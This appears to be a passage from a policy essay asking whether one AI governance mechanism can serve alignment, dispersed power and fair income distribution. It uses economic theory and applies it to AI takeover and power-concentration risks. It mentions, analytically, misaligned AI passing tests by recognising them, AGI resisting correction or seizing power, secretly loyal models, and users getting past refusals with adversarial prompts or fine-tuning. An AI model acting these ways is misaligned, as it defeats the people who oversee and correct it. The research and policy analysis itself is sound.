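Lewis, crediting Owen Cotton-Barratt, argues that heavy tails stretch the cloud of points until it narrows to a tip, where one option can be furthest out on both goals. Whether this happens depends on where the extreme scores come from. Malevergne and Sornette (2002) explain in *Tail Dependence of Factor Models* that stretching each scale separately leaves the dependence between two variables unchanged. For example, if we replace every normal score x with e^x, the new scores follow a lognormal distribution, which has a much longer upper tail. The best options are now far ahead of the rest, but every option keeps its rank, so the same options win and the odds in the table stay the same.

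Heavy tails do help if the extreme scores on both goals have a shared source. *Investigating Extreme Dependences* considers a case where the second score equals α times the first, plus a separate component. Both the first score and the separate component follow power laws, which make extreme values especially common. If their tails are equally heavy, with exponent ν, an option with an extremely high first score has a 1/(1 + (σ/α)^ν) chance of being equally extreme on the second, where σ is the size of the separate component relative to the first score. With ν = 3 and α twice as large as σ, the chance is 89 percent. It rises to 100 percent if the separate component has thinner tails than the first score, and falls to zero if it has fatter ones. If the scores are normally distributed, the chance is zero for any correlation below 1.

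The case for halting superintelligence may have a shared source of this kind. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that superintelligence built with current methods would kill everyone, a proposal's score on all three goals depends largely on whether it prevents this, because people must be alive to receive income or contest decisions. A halt could then plausibly be best for all three. For someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely, the separate effects on power and income matter much more, and a halt that is best for one goal is as unlikely as any other option to be best for all three.

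Research on Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking a goal once people pursue the measure, shows how much harm a fat-tailed separate component can do. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that if the gap between measure and goal is normally distributed, their correlation fades very slowly as the measure rises. If the gap follows a power law, the correlation can become negative, so that pushing the measure further damages the goal. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) finds that the outcome also depends on how the gap is related to the goal. Choosing the proposal that scores highest on alignment in the hope that it will also serve distribution carries the same risk.

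Heavy tails also affect how much is lost by compromising. *Fat Tails Discourage Compromise* (niplav, 2024) simulated options for helping wild animals, scoring each for popularity and effectiveness. When both scores were normally distributed, some options did well on both. When both were lognormally distributed, which gives heavier tails, the best options were excellent on one score and poor on the other. When one score was normal and the other lognormal, the result was unclear.

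Suppose a specialised option scores 3 on one goal and 0 on the other, while a compromise scores 2 on both. The compromise has the higher total, 4 against 3. If we replace each score x with e^x, the specialised option has the higher total, about 21 against 15. Lewis and niplav therefore don't contradict each other, since Lewis asks whether one option is best for both goals and niplav asks what we lose by choosing one that is best for neither.

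A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum doubted that this advice would work in practice. People often can't tell a good option from an outstanding one, so someone who aims for the extreme may end up with an option that is mediocre on one goal and useless on the other. The commenter gave an example from pandemic prevention, without vouching for the details. Portable air cleaners might do a lot for everyday health but little to prevent human extinction, while germ-killing ultraviolet lamps in bunkers might do the opposite. Making such lamps cheap enough for general use might do fairly well on both goals, and many people would choose that. niplav replied that even a random pick from the top 30 percent on one goal would usually be quite good on that goal, and doubted that people can reliably find options in the top 30 percent on both. The commenter answered that people who could find such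 options should always choose them, but was left unsure what to think.

Another objection, posted in reply to *Fat Tails Discourage Compromise*, was that choosing between two goals requires comparing them on some scale, and the choice of scale affects the answer. If each further gain on a goal is worth less than the one before, scoring options by their value to people may remove the long tail and make compromises attractive again. Adding scores also assumes that success on one goal can make up for failure on another, but a generous dividend can't compensate for losing control to AI. If a society needs at least a tolerable result on all three goals, it should judge each option by its worst score. By that measure, the compromise in the calculation wins with either set of numbers.

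People who can choose several options may not need to compromise. Stefan Schubert commented that he and Lucius Caviola recommend splitting donations between a highly effective charity and the donor's favourite one, and niplav had a similar idea. For AI, this would mean combining several specialised measures instead of relying on one mechanism that is moderately good at everything.

### Climate change and air pollution

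The best plan for slowing climate change is not the best plan for cleaning the air, even though the two goals are unusually compatible because burning less coal serves both. *Optimizing Emissions Reductions from the U.S. Power Sector* (Sergi, Adams and colleagues, 2020) models where the United States should replace power plants with new wind, solar or gas plants to meet a target for cutting carbon dioxide. It compares the best plan for the climate alone with the best plan for climate and health together.

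The plans differed mainly in location. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage to the climate wherever it comes from, whereas soot and sulphur harm the people who live downwind. The model closed many coal plants in the West and Southwest when it counted only climate damage, and closed more in the Midwest and Mid-Atlantic when it also counted health damage. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *New publication from Adams, Muller, Robinson, and Sergi* (2021), a climate policy that prioritises the places with the worst health damage can bring substantial additional benefits. *Health co-benefits of climate change mitigation depend on strategic power plant retirements* (2021), an analysis of individual plants under different future policies, also found that cutting emissions does not automatically reduce deaths from air pollution.

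The climate-only plan would still have improved health by closing coal plants and sparing some people from breathing their smoke, but it wasn't the best plan for health. Sergi and colleagues could look for the best combined plan because their model estimated the damage to both climate and health. Policymakers have no comparable way to weigh a lower risk of AI takeover against a fairer division of income.

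### Good for all three

Lewis's argument counts strongly against the claim that a proposal is best for all three goals, but hardly at all against the claim that it is good for all three. Under weak convergence, being best for one goal is evidence of doing well on the others. The best of ten options typically scores about 1.5 standard deviations above average on the goal it is best for. If scores on the goals correlate at 0.5, its expected score on each of the other two is about 0.77 standard deviations above average, which is better than roughly three-quarters of the options. Lewis writes that when the best option for one cause is judged by another, "it is pretty likely it will be pretty good". He also finds it much less suspicious to say that a vegan diet is best for animals, generally better for health and the environment, and worse for taste. A supporter of the Sanders fund could make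 a similarly modest claim that the fund is the best option for distribution, gives the public some power over AI companies, and does a little for alignment.

This reassurance depends on the correlation being positive. If r is 0, the best option for one goal is likely to be only average on the others, and if r is negative, it is likely to be below average. These averages are relative to the options under discussion. If most of those options would make AI safer, an average one would too, but if most would make it more dangerous, even an above-average one might do harm. Whether public ownership would make AI safer at all therefore depends on what the owners would do, and can't be inferred from the correlation between scores.

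## One instrument and several targets: results from economics

A policymaker can usually adjust a proposal instead of accepting or rejecting it. Bernie Sanders's wealth fund could take 10 or 50 percent of each AI company, and a developer could publish the weights of its smaller models and keep the largest ones closed. Since the 1950s, economists have studied how much such adjustments can achieve when a policymaker has several goals. They distinguish instruments, which a policymaker can set (such as a tax rate), from targets, which are the outcomes the policymaker wants (such as full employment).

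### Counting instruments and targets

Economic models usually take government policy as given and predict the outcome. In *Interdependence and Consistency of Economic Policies* (1952), Jan Tinbergen, the first director of the Dutch government's economic planning bureau, instead started from the outcomes a government wants and worked back to the policies that would produce them. There may be no combination of policies that produces them all, exactly one, or many.

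In the simplest version, every effect is proportional to the size of the policy:

y = Cu + c

Here y lists the m targets, and u lists the settings of the n instruments. The matrix C contains the effect of one unit of each instrument on each target, and c contains the values the targets would have with every instrument at zero. A government that wants the outcomes y* has to solve Cu = y* − c, a set of m equations with n unknowns. It can do this for every possible y* only if the rank of C is m. The rank is the number of independent directions in which the instruments can move the targets, and it cannot exceed n. The government therefore needs at least as many independent instruments as it has independent targets, which is Tinbergen's rule. If the two numbers are equal, the only setting that works is u = C⁻¹(y* − c).

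A government can have enough instruments and still miss its targets because the instruments do not have separate effects, as Acocella, Di Bartolomeo and Hughes Hallett (2011) point out in *The theory of economic policy*. For example, publishing a public laboratory's model weights and paying private developers to publish theirs might change safety, power and access in the same proportions. A government that can do both would then have only one instrument under the rule.

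Under Tinbergen's rule, every measure in a package may affect all three goals, and some of the effects may be harmful, as long as the government can set the other measures to offset them.

The rule also allows one instrument to hit several targets by luck. Acocella and Di Bartolomeo (2005), in *Non-neutrality of economic policy*, distinguish being able to reach any combination of targets from being able to reach one particular combination. A single instrument moves three targets along a line through three-dimensional space, and it can deliver all three if the combination the government wants happens to lie on that line.

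### An invented example

Suppose a government controls z, the share of AI capability that developers release openly, which runs from 0 (none) to 1 (all). Open release makes misuse easier, but it spreads power and gives more people access. On invented scales where a higher score is better:

- Safety = 10 − 8z
- Dispersed power = 2 + 7z
- Access = 4 + 5z

The government wants each score to reach at least 7. The safety score reaches 7 only if z is 0.375 or less. The access score requires a z of at least 0.6, and the dispersed power score requires at least 0.714, so no value of z meets all three targets.

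The government now has a second instrument, h, which is spending on defences against misuse. Each unit of h adds 5 to safety and affects nothing else. The government can meet all three requirements by setting z at 0.72 and h at 0.6.

| Open release (z) | Defensive spending (h) | Safety | Dispersed power | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.375 | 0 | 7 | 4.63 | 5.88 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 5.2 | 6.2 | 7 |
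| 0.72 | 0 | 4.24 | 7.04 | 7.6 |
| 0.72 | 0.6 | 7.24 | 7.04 | 7.6 |

Two instruments are enough for three targets here because the government set minimum levels, whereas Tinbergen's rule applies to exact values. For dispersed power to be exactly 7, z has to be 0.714, which puts access at 7.57. To bring all three scores to exactly 7, the government would need a third instrument to reduce access, which nobody wants.

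With minimum levels, the number of instruments needed depends on how many of the targets conflict. In the example, any release large enough to disperse power also provides enough access, so the only conflict is between safety and the other two. That conflict disappears if the government sets lower minimums. With a minimum of 5 on each score, any z between 0.43 and 0.625 meets all three targets without defensive spending. The highest minimum that open release can meet alone is 5.73, at a z of about 0.53. Someone who argues that open release is enough for all three goals therefore has to specify the level of safety they require.

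A second instrument must also be strong enough. The smallest h that works is about 0.54, so the government would fall just short if the budget limited h to 0.5.

### When there are too few instruments

A government with too few instruments to meet all its targets still has to choose a policy. Henri Theil, another Dutch economist, wrote in *On the Theory of Economic Policy* (1956) that Tinbergen's analysis was well suited to further development. According to Acocella and colleagues, his main step was to replace the fixed targets with a loss that the policymaker minimizes. The usual formula gives each target a weight and squares each miss, so that large misses count disproportionately.

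With open release as the only instrument and equal weights, the loss in the example is:

(3 − 8z)² + (7z − 5)² + (5z − 3)²

It is smallest when z is 74/138, or about 0.54. Safety is then 5.71, dispersed power 5.75 and access 6.68, so the best available policy misses all three targets. A government that gave safety ten times the weight of each of the other targets would set z at about 0.41. Safety would rise to 6.75 and dispersed power would fall to 4.84. Two people who agree on every effect of open release can therefore disagree about how much of it to allow. A supporter who calls one mechanism the best overall compromise is relying on a set of weights and should say what they are.

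A government with too few instruments to reach all its targets may still reach some of them exactly. Acocella and Di Bartolomeo imagine a government with two separate problems, one with two targets and two instruments, the other with three targets and two instruments. It has five targets and only four instruments in total, but it can solve the first problem exactly and compromise only on the second. Similarly, a country might have enough instruments to divide AI income as it wished, but too few to meet its targets for safety and power. If it judged its whole AI policy by the failure to reach every target, it might abandon a tax that was working.

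In *Problems of planning economic policy* (1998), Tinbergen describes fixed targets as a simplification, not the real aim of policy. He says economists need them because they know too little to maximise social welfare directly. His list of aims includes the consumption of goods, equitable distribution, justice and freedom. He notes that a government's aims may contradict one another, and that beyond a certain point a society can have more of one only by giving up some of another.

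The calculations also assume that nobody responds to the policy in a way that changes its effects. The economist Robert Lucas criticised this assumption in 1976, because people who foresee a policy may adjust to it. In the example, attackers might study the new defences, and a unit of h would then add less than 5 to safety. Acocella and colleagues describe how later economists modelled these reactions as a game in which each player has its own targets and instruments. If two players each have enough instruments to reach their own targets, but want different values for the same target, the game has no equilibrium. A government that wanted z at 0.375 would have this problem with a foreign developer who wanted it at 1 and could publish a model at any time, so the government would only partly control open release.

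### Goals that are hard to measure

Most AI policies work through a company, a regulator or a fund manager who decides where to direct effort. A policymaker can try to influence that decision with rewards, but only by rewarding what someone can measure. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with the dispute over paying teachers by their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to focus on the basic skills tested and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing.

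The paper models a worker who divides effort between tasks. Suppose an employer can measure the results of task 1 but not those of task 2, and pays a fixed wage plus a bonus for task 1. The worker puts more effort into each task until a little more would cost more than it brings in. A larger bonus draws effort towards task 1. If that makes effort on task 2 more costly, because the worker has less time and attention left, the worker does less of task 2. The best bonus is proportional to:

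B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂

B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of a little more effort on each task. The fraction C₁₂/C₂₂ is the amount of effort on task 2 that each extra unit on task 1 displaces. Suppose more effort on task 1 is worth 3, more on task 2 is worth 5, and each unit of the first displaces 0.8 of the second. The result is 3 − (5 × 0.8) = −1, so even a small bonus would destroy more value than it created. If effort on each task makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative, so the second term adds to the first and the bonus should be larger. Noisy measurements and a worker's dislike of risk are further reasons to keep the bonus small.

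In one version of the model, Holmstrom and Milgrom find that the best contract has no bonus. A homeowner can easily check whether a builder finishes on time, but not whether the builder gives careful attention to detail. If the job is worthless without that attention, any reward for speed does harm, so a fixed fee is better. This result depends on the builder doing a reasonable amount of work for a fixed fee. An AI company that gains nothing from safety work might do very little of it even if nobody rewarded speed.

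The fast-food industry fits the theory. Franchisees, who own their restaurants, keep at least 90 percent of each extra dollar of sales. Managers of near-identical chain-owned restaurants usually get no explicit bonus for sales or profit. A manager with a large bonus could raise this year's sales by neglecting the restaurant's long-term value, whereas a franchisee who did the same would bear the loss in value. This evidence is only suggestive, because franchisees and managers may differ in other ways.

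The three AI goals differ in how easily anyone can measure them:

- **Distribution** is the easiest. A government can count dividend payments and users, and tax records show incomes, though with a delay and some concealment.
- **Power concentration** is harder. Market shares and computing capacity are easy to count, but the question is whether anyone could still contest the decisions of the people in charge. That may become clear only when someone tries.
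- **Alignment** is probably the hardest. Testers can count the instructions a model disobeys, but a capable misaligned system might behave well because it recognised the test.

This ranking suggests a weakness in giving one body all three jobs. Every American could see the dividend from Sanders's fund. If the fund's commissioners voted to stop a dangerous project, the public would see a smaller dividend but could not tell whether the vote had prevented a disaster. Political pressure would then draw the commissioners towards income, much like the teachers' bonus. But commissioners might also care about safety for its own sake, just as many teachers care about curiosity.

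Holmstrom and Milgrom find that an employer with two workers should give the easily measured tasks to one and the rest to the other, and reward the first more strongly for results. In AI policy, a fund could be judged on its returns, while a safety inspectorate had a fixed budget and no share of the income. An employer can also protect a task that it cannot measure by restricting activities that compete with that task for the worker's attention. Limiting how quickly companies may release new models would similarly reduce what they gain from neglecting safety.

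The multitask model therefore supports using several mechanisms instead of one when one goal is hard to measure and competes for effort with another that is easy to measure. It also supports designing the mechanisms together, because the best reward for one task depends on what else the same people have to do.

### Measures that strengthen each other

A package has a stronger justification if its parts work better together. Two measures are complements when each is worth more with the other in place. *The Whole Is More Than the Sum of Its Parts*, a review of research on organisations, defines complementarity as an interplay in which doing more of one thing raises the return from doing more of the other. If V(a, b) is the value of a policy, with 1 for a measure in place and 0 for one left out, two measures are complements when:

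V(1, 1) − V(0, 1) > V(1, 0) − V(0, 0)

The left side is what the first measure adds when the second is present, and the right side is what it adds alone.

Milgrom and Roberts (1990), in *The Economics of Modern Manufacturing*, used this idea to explain why firms were making many changes at once, replacing mass production with flexible equipment, a wider range of products, higher quality, faster responses to customers and new forms of organisation. Flexible machines are worth more to a firm that often changes its products, and frequent changes cost less for a firm with flexible machines. A mass producer that tried either change alone might lose money and conclude that both were bad ideas. The paper's mathematics does not require smooth, gradual adjustments, so it can deal with such large changes.

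Complementary measures do not always have to stand or fall together. The table gives two invented cases, and the measures are complements in both.

| Measures adopted | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Only the first | 2 | −2 |
| Only the second | 3 | −1 |
| Both | 7 | 7 |

In case 1, a government that could get only one measure through its legislature should still adopt it, but in case 2 it should adopt both or neither. Supporters of an all-or-nothing package need to show that their measures resemble case 2, not just that they work well together.

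In the example as first described, each unit of defensive spending (h) adds 5 to safety whatever the level of open release (z), so the two are not complements in their effect on safety. They look like complements only if success means every score reaching 7, which neither can achieve alone. But suppose that openly released models also help defenders, as the companies behind the open-weights letter argue, and safety is 10 − 8z + 5h + 2zh. With z at 0.72, the defensive spending needed for a safety score of 7 then falls from 0.55 to 0.43. A supporter who claims that two measures work better together can make the claim precise by naming the one that becomes more effective, and researchers can then test it in a field trial that compares each measure alone with both together.

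Testing a whole package is harder. *The Whole Is More Than the Sum of Its Parts* recommends studying many elements of an organisation together, because a selected few represent the whole system less well. But a government that can adopt or omit each of three measures has eight possible combinations, and with six measures it has 64. Few countries could try even eight versions of an AI policy.

### Fixing one problem while another remains

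A measure that would be part of an ideal policy can do harm if the rest of that policy is missing. This is the main lesson of the theory of second best, which is closely associated with a 1956 article by the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster (Gradoz, 2025, *A Note on the Origins of The General Theory of Second Best*). They considered an economy in which one of the conditions for the best possible outcome cannot be met. In general, meeting the other conditions is then no longer desirable, even where it is still possible.

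Suppose one company sells an AI service. The price buyers will pay is 10 minus the quantity sold. Each unit costs 2 to supply and does 3 worth of harm to outsiders, for instance by enabling fraud. The government can break up the monopoly, make sellers pay for the harm, or do both. Net benefit is the service's value to buyers minus the supply cost and the harm to outsiders.

| Policy | Quantity sold | Net benefit |
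|---|---|---|
| Leave the monopoly alone | 4 | 12 |
| Break it up | 8 | 8 |
| Charge it for the harm | 2.5 | 9.4 |
| Do both | 5 | 12.5 |

Each reform makes things worse when the government adopts it alone. The monopolist's high price holds down sales, which limits the harm. Competition alone removes that restraint and doubles sales, taking them past the best level of 5. The charge alone cuts sales that were already slightly too low. With both reforms, sales reach 5.

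This supports a package when two problems partly offset each other and the government can fix both. Someone who wants to disperse power by breaking up AI companies should therefore ask whether the companies' market power is holding back something dangerous. Whether a breakup helps also depends on the size of the harm. If each unit caused only 1 worth of harm, breaking up the monopoly would raise net benefit from 20 to 24 even without a charge.

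Packages are vulnerable to the same problem. A treaty that covered AI safety, competition and income would leave other problems unsolved, such as weak courts or a hostile state outside the agreement. A larger package could do more harm than a smaller one if it removed something that was limiting one of those problems.

Economists disagree about what a government should do when it knows too little to calculate the best policy. Yew-Kwang Ng argued that in that case it should often follow the ideal rules one at a time. In *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory* (2012), Lipsey disputes this, because the effect of any single change depends on the circumstances in which the government makes it.

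*The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think* extends the theory's mathematics, which is not specific to prices and markets, to the choice of moral and political principles. If a society cannot fully meet one principle, such as keeping every powerful AI under democratic control, coming closer to its ideal in other respects may not be an improvement.

### All at once or one after another

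A government that wants several reforms also has to decide whether to introduce them together. Economists debated this after 1989, when Eastern European countries were replacing planned economies with markets. Supporters of a "big bang" wanted to free prices, stabilise the currency and privatise state companies as quickly as possible. Gradualists wanted to begin with some reforms and learn from the results.

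In *Transition*, Roland (2003) describes two main arguments that supporters made for a big bang. The first was that the reforms were complements, so introducing only some of them would bring few benefits. The second was that partial reform would create groups that profited from it and would block further change. Roland replies that these arguments are inconsistent. If the reforms are strong complements, partial reform works badly and cannot last, so the country has to either complete the reforms or reverse them.

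In *The Design of Reform Packages under Uncertainty*, Dewatripont and Roland (1995) modelled a government choosing reforms without knowing how they will turn out. They found that gradual packages may be easier to start, and that a government should arrange its reforms so that the early ones create support for the later ones. Roland explains that voters who like the result of the first reform will accept a less popular second one if they would otherwise lose what they have gained. The government should therefore begin with the reform most likely to turn out well. If it begins with a painful one, voters may demand a return to the old system.

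A simple calculation brings out the value of learning. Let q be the chance that the reforms fail, R the cost of reversing all of them, r the cost of reversing only the first, and d the cost of delay. If the first reform reveals whether the whole plan will succeed, going gradually is better when:

q(R − r) > d

With an even chance of failure, reversal costs of 6 and 2, and a delay cost of 1, the left side is 2, so gradual reform is better. If the first reform reveals nothing until the second is in place, the government incurs the delay cost without learning anything. Introducing a whole package at once is therefore most attractive when its parts are useless or harmful alone, when the delay cost is high, or when the government could reverse the whole package cheaply. A brief political opportunity also favours acting at once, because the second reform may not be possible later.

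Since developers cannot recall published weights, the government in the invented example has a reason to build the defences before releasing capability in stages, which keeps safety above 7 throughout. Releasing 72 percent of capability first would leave safety at 4.24 until the defences were ready, and people could keep misusing the released models even if the defences were never built.

A different order might be better politically. A government could first start an AI wealth fund with a popular dividend and hope that voters would later accept strict safety rules. Roland's argument supports this order only if voters would lose the dividend if the rules were not adopted. If they could keep it either way, the fund would give many people a financial reason to oppose any rule that reduced AI companies' profits.

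## Where alignment, dispersed power and fair distribution conflict

The invented scores for open release were based on an assumed but unexplained conflict between safety and dispersed power. In practice, an AI that obeys its operators may help them dominate everyone else. Giving many people capable AI may help the few who want to kill on a large scale. A generous state income may leave citizens with no say over the machines that produce it. Some of these conflicts may come from the goals themselves, but others come from methods that developers and governments could change.

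### Alignment and misuse

Friederich's case against obedient AGI relies on defining a completely aligned AGI as one that tries to do whatever its operators want, which means they can use it to subjugate other people. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung agree that the danger is serious, but they don't think a definition can establish it. They treat the conflict between alignment and preventing misuse as a tradeoff that depends on circumstances and that researchers have to investigate empirically.

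The tradeoff exists only if misaligned AGI is also dangerous. The usual argument is that power and resources help with almost any goal, so a misaligned AGI would have a reason to take them from people. Sharadin objected in 2024 that extreme power may serve a goal no better than moderate power, and that disempowering humanity has drawbacks. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that these drawbacks would be small for an AGI far more capable than people. They add that some goals, such as maximising pleasure, have no limit in time or space, so more resources would always help, unlike with a limited goal such as having fun tonight. They conclude that some misaligned systems would be less likely to attempt a takeover than others.

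The risk of misuse depends heavily on the alignment target. An AGI that serves only a company's directors gives no weight to anyone else's interests, and nothing limits how far the directors can use it against outsiders. If the target includes every being with moral claims, there are no outsiders, and Friederich's argument from the definition fails. But developers may not choose such a broad target. According to *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, an essay on artificial superintelligence, it is fairly likely that the first AGIs will follow somebody's instructions instead of a set of values. Developers who did build an AGI to serve everyone could later retrain it to serve themselves.

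Alignment also comes in degrees. An AGI might be aligned enough not to seize power, but not enough for its owner to rely on it throughout a long plot against a government. This would reduce the risks of both AI takeover and human misuse. But partial alignment could also leave both risks in place, if an AGI were obedient enough to help a terrorist make one pathogen and still inclined to seize power for itself.

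Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also distinguish static from dynamic alignment. A statically aligned system keeps its target's present goals even if the target's goals later change, while a dynamically aligned system updates its goals to match. Suppose a president orders an AGI to protect the constitution and later decides to abolish elections. A statically aligned AGI would go on protecting the constitution and wouldn't help with the coup, but a dynamically aligned one would. However, if the original order turned out to be a terrible mistake, a statically aligned AGI would go on carrying it out and might resist correction. Static alignment therefore carries more risk of AI takeover, and dynamic alignment more risk of misuse.

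The paper then considers the techniques that developers use in practice. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and developers train the first model to produce answers that the second predicts people will prefer. Constitutional AI works similarly, but a language model provides the feedback. In representation engineering, researchers identify the activity inside a model that corresponds to a trait such as honesty, then insert it to change how the model behaves.

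These techniques all give people finer control over a model, whatever they want to use it for. Representation engineering can make a model more honest or less honest. *Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback* acknowledges that its method also makes it easier to train harmful systems. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, which helps prevent misuse, but users keep finding prompts that get around the refusals. A small amount of further training can also remove the refusals and leave the model still able to follow instructions well. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that a model that wasn't trained to be helpful or honest would be much less useful to a criminal, even if it had never learned to refuse.

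The way a developer releases a model affects how many people can exploit a technique. Anyone who can use the model can try adversarial prompts, which are inputs designed to defeat its safeguards. Retraining requires either open weights or a service that lets customers adjust the model. Representation engineering requires access to the model's internal activity, which open weights also provide.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung have less evidence that alignment techniques raise the risk of a catastrophe. They cite two 2024 studies in which people with access to a language model and the internet did not produce significantly better plans for a biological attack than people with the internet alone. They also cite 2025 reports from OpenAI and Anthropic suggesting that newer models give more help. They discuss only a few techniques, call the matter "necessarily speculative", and do not measure how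 much any technique adds to the risk.

Some technical work may avoid the tradeoff. Robustness research aims to keep a system's behaviour stable on unusual or hostile inputs, so it could make refusals harder to get around without giving anyone new control over the system's goals. An AGI with the goal of resisting misuse might also be very good at it. However, many safety researchers want AI to be corrigible, meaning people can correct it or change its goals. A dictator who gained control of a corrigible AGI could change its goals too.

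Some social measures may reduce the risks of both AI takeover and misuse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung suggest slowing races between developers, requiring outside experts to assess a model before its release, and making companies liable for harm. They see no clear reason why a measure that works well against one risk would make the other more likely, so they give social measures more weight than narrow technical ones. This supports the claim that one mechanism can help with two problems, although their argument is based on plausibility and they offer no trials.

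### The chance that a few people take control

Even if developers solve alignment, a few people could still take control. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), published in the newsletter of the research organisation Forethought, puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at about 23 percent. This estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend.

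The 23 percent figure combines nonplus's direct guesses with a simple model that takes more detailed guesses as inputs. Breaking a guess into parts can expose inconsistencies, but it adds no observations, and small changes in the parts can change the result a lot. For example, if a takeover needed three steps with a 50 percent chance each, the overall chance would be 12.5 percent, but at 60 percent each it would be 21.6 percent. nonplus gives wide ranges around the estimates, so the 23 percent is one person's judgement that the danger is substantial, and a well-informed person could reasonably choose a much lower or higher number.

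More than half of this risk involves presidents, prime ministers or dictators. nonplus considers the two likeliest routes to be an autocracy pulling ahead of democratic countries in AI and the elected leader of a democracy joining forces with a leading AI company. Routes in which only a company leader takes control add up to about 8 percent, mainly because the company's government could notice the threat and intervene. If nonplus is right, transferring control from companies to governments would reduce the smaller risk, from company leaders, but might increase the larger risk, from political leaders. For example, the Sanders fund's votes would help to restrain a company leader, but a president who had captured the fund's commission could use the company's AI more easily.

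In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Cotra (2026) is more worried about companies. The top AI companies have been within a few months of one another. If AI greatly accelerates AI research, a lead of a few months could become an enormous gap in capability, and police and soldiers might have to rely on the leading company's AI even to protect themselves from that AI. The company could also keep its best system to itself and use it to develop weapons. nonplus assumes that a government would notice and intervene in time, so they disagree partly about how fast the gap would grow. Linch, a reader, replied to Cotra that governments would probably nationalise the companies, at least in part, which would bring its own dangers of concentrated power.

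Keeping several companies at the same level might prevent any one of them from dominating, but Cotra points out that this conflicts with preventing an AI takeover, because a closer race leaves each company less time for work on alignment and control. She prefers two other measures, which would require companies to offer for sale any model they use internally and to train their models to obey the law rather than the company. The second would include internal controls to stop anyone from secretly training a model to do otherwise. An outside body would have to verify both measures.

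The internal controls matter because a model could appear to serve the public while secretly serving one person. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) list such secret loyalties among the main risk factors for a coup, along with exclusive access to powerful capabilities and AI workers openly loyal to an institution's leader. They recommend setting rules for legitimate uses of AI, enforcing those rules with technical measures, and giving several institutions the means to prevent a coup. Alignment techniques could help build both law-abiding and secretly loyal systems, so the conflict here is mainly over who chooses a system's goals and who can check them.

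Even if better alignment raises the chance of rule by a few, it may lower the total chance that people lose control of the future. Suppose superintelligence arrives. Let a be the chance that developers solve alignment, and t the chance that AI takes over if they do not. If we accept nonplus's 23 percent, the chance of one disaster or the other is:

(1 − a)t + 0.23a

If t is 60 percent, raising a from 50 to 90 percent cuts the chance of an AI takeover from 30 to 6 percent but raises the chance of control by a few people from 11.5 to 20.7 percent. The total falls from 41.5 to 26.7 percent. Better alignment would raise the total only if t were below 23 percent. The calculation treats both disasters as equally bad and assumes that the way developers solve alignment doesn't affect the 23 percent. That figure might fall if they trained their models to obey the law rather than a person.

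### Weapons that favour the attacker

A weapon is offence-dominant when attacking with it is much cheaper than defending against it. The essay *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* argues that AI could make such weapons cheap to design, and that the cost of training a capable AI falls quickly as algorithms improve. More and more people could then cause a catastrophe. Mutual deterrence might restrain two rival governments, but it becomes less reliable as more people get the weapon, because some may be irrational or willing to die. The essay concludes that the only dependable protection is to stop the capability from spreading, and that only an authority with a strategic advantage over everyone else could enforce this.

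The number of people with the weapon can matter more than how dangerous each of them is. If each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of using it in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of an attack that year is 0.02 percent with two people and 63 percent with 10,000.

The essay predicts that the American and Chinese governments will nationalise the first laboratories to build superintelligence. They might then restrict everyone else's access, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. Other people could still use AI once the authorities had blocked its dangerous functions. A company might use a superhuman AI medical researcher to develop drugs, but could not use it to make a pathogen.

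Preventing misuse here conflicts directly with dispersing power, because the authority could use the same advantage against the people it protects. The essay argues that most people would probably still be fine. Superintelligence would produce so much that its controllers could give everyone a comfortable life while giving up very little, so a few altruists among them would be enough to provide it. The other controllers could not easily overrule these altruists, because the altruists would also have offence-dominant weapons and could threaten to retaliate.

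A commenter on the essay rejected this completely, arguing that many people want to dominate others more than they want to help them, so the rulers' whims would produce "power abuse, with maybe a little altruism here and there". North Korea's nuclear weapons protect its government from foreigners, but its citizens have no similar protection from their government. The commenter also thought a small group should be able to harm the powerful, because people keep their freedom only while they remain a threat. Peasants, for example, became politically important when firearms let them kill knights.

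The comparison with firearms has limits. Guns did not always help the weak, because kings and colonial armies had them too. A peasant could also aim a gun at one knight, whereas a pathogen would spread to bystanders. If ordinary people had only indiscriminate weapons, threatening to use them would protect those people poorly and endanger everyone. But the commenter's objection to relying on rulers' generosity does not depend on this history.

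Stronger defences are an alternative to concentrating power. If defences stopped 99 of every 100 attacks in the example, the yearly chance that any of the 10,000 potential attackers succeeds would fall from 63 percent to about 1 percent. Laboratories could screen orders for dangerous DNA, cities could test wastewater for new diseases, and AI could find and repair faults in software.

The essay argues that such defences are unlikely to cover every weapon. An attacker could release two pandemics at once, or avoid missile defences by hiding a nuclear bomb in a shipping container. Monitoring and antibiotics might not work against mirror life, hypothetical organisms made of mirror-image versions of life's usual molecules. The essay says defence can win in some areas, such as cryptography, but the plan would fail if even one cheap and catastrophic weapon had no good defence. It also says that defensive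 spending has to grow exponentially as threats and attackers multiply, but it gives no calculation, and each new threat might add only a fixed cost. Its argument that attackers can choose the weakest defence is more convincing, and Goertzel also concedes this point. The commenter doubts that any weapon could let a small group defeat a major power, because bioweapons act slowly and one swarm of drones can stop another. Even so, a weapon could kill millions of people without defeating a government.

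A different response is to use the delay between closed and open models. Open-weight models usually trail the best closed ones, so a dangerous ability tends to appear first in systems whose developers can restrict access. Helen Toner has proposed using such "adaptation buffers" to prepare society before the ability becomes widespread. Anthropic did something similar in April 2026 by giving its Claude Mythos Preview model to selected organisations first.

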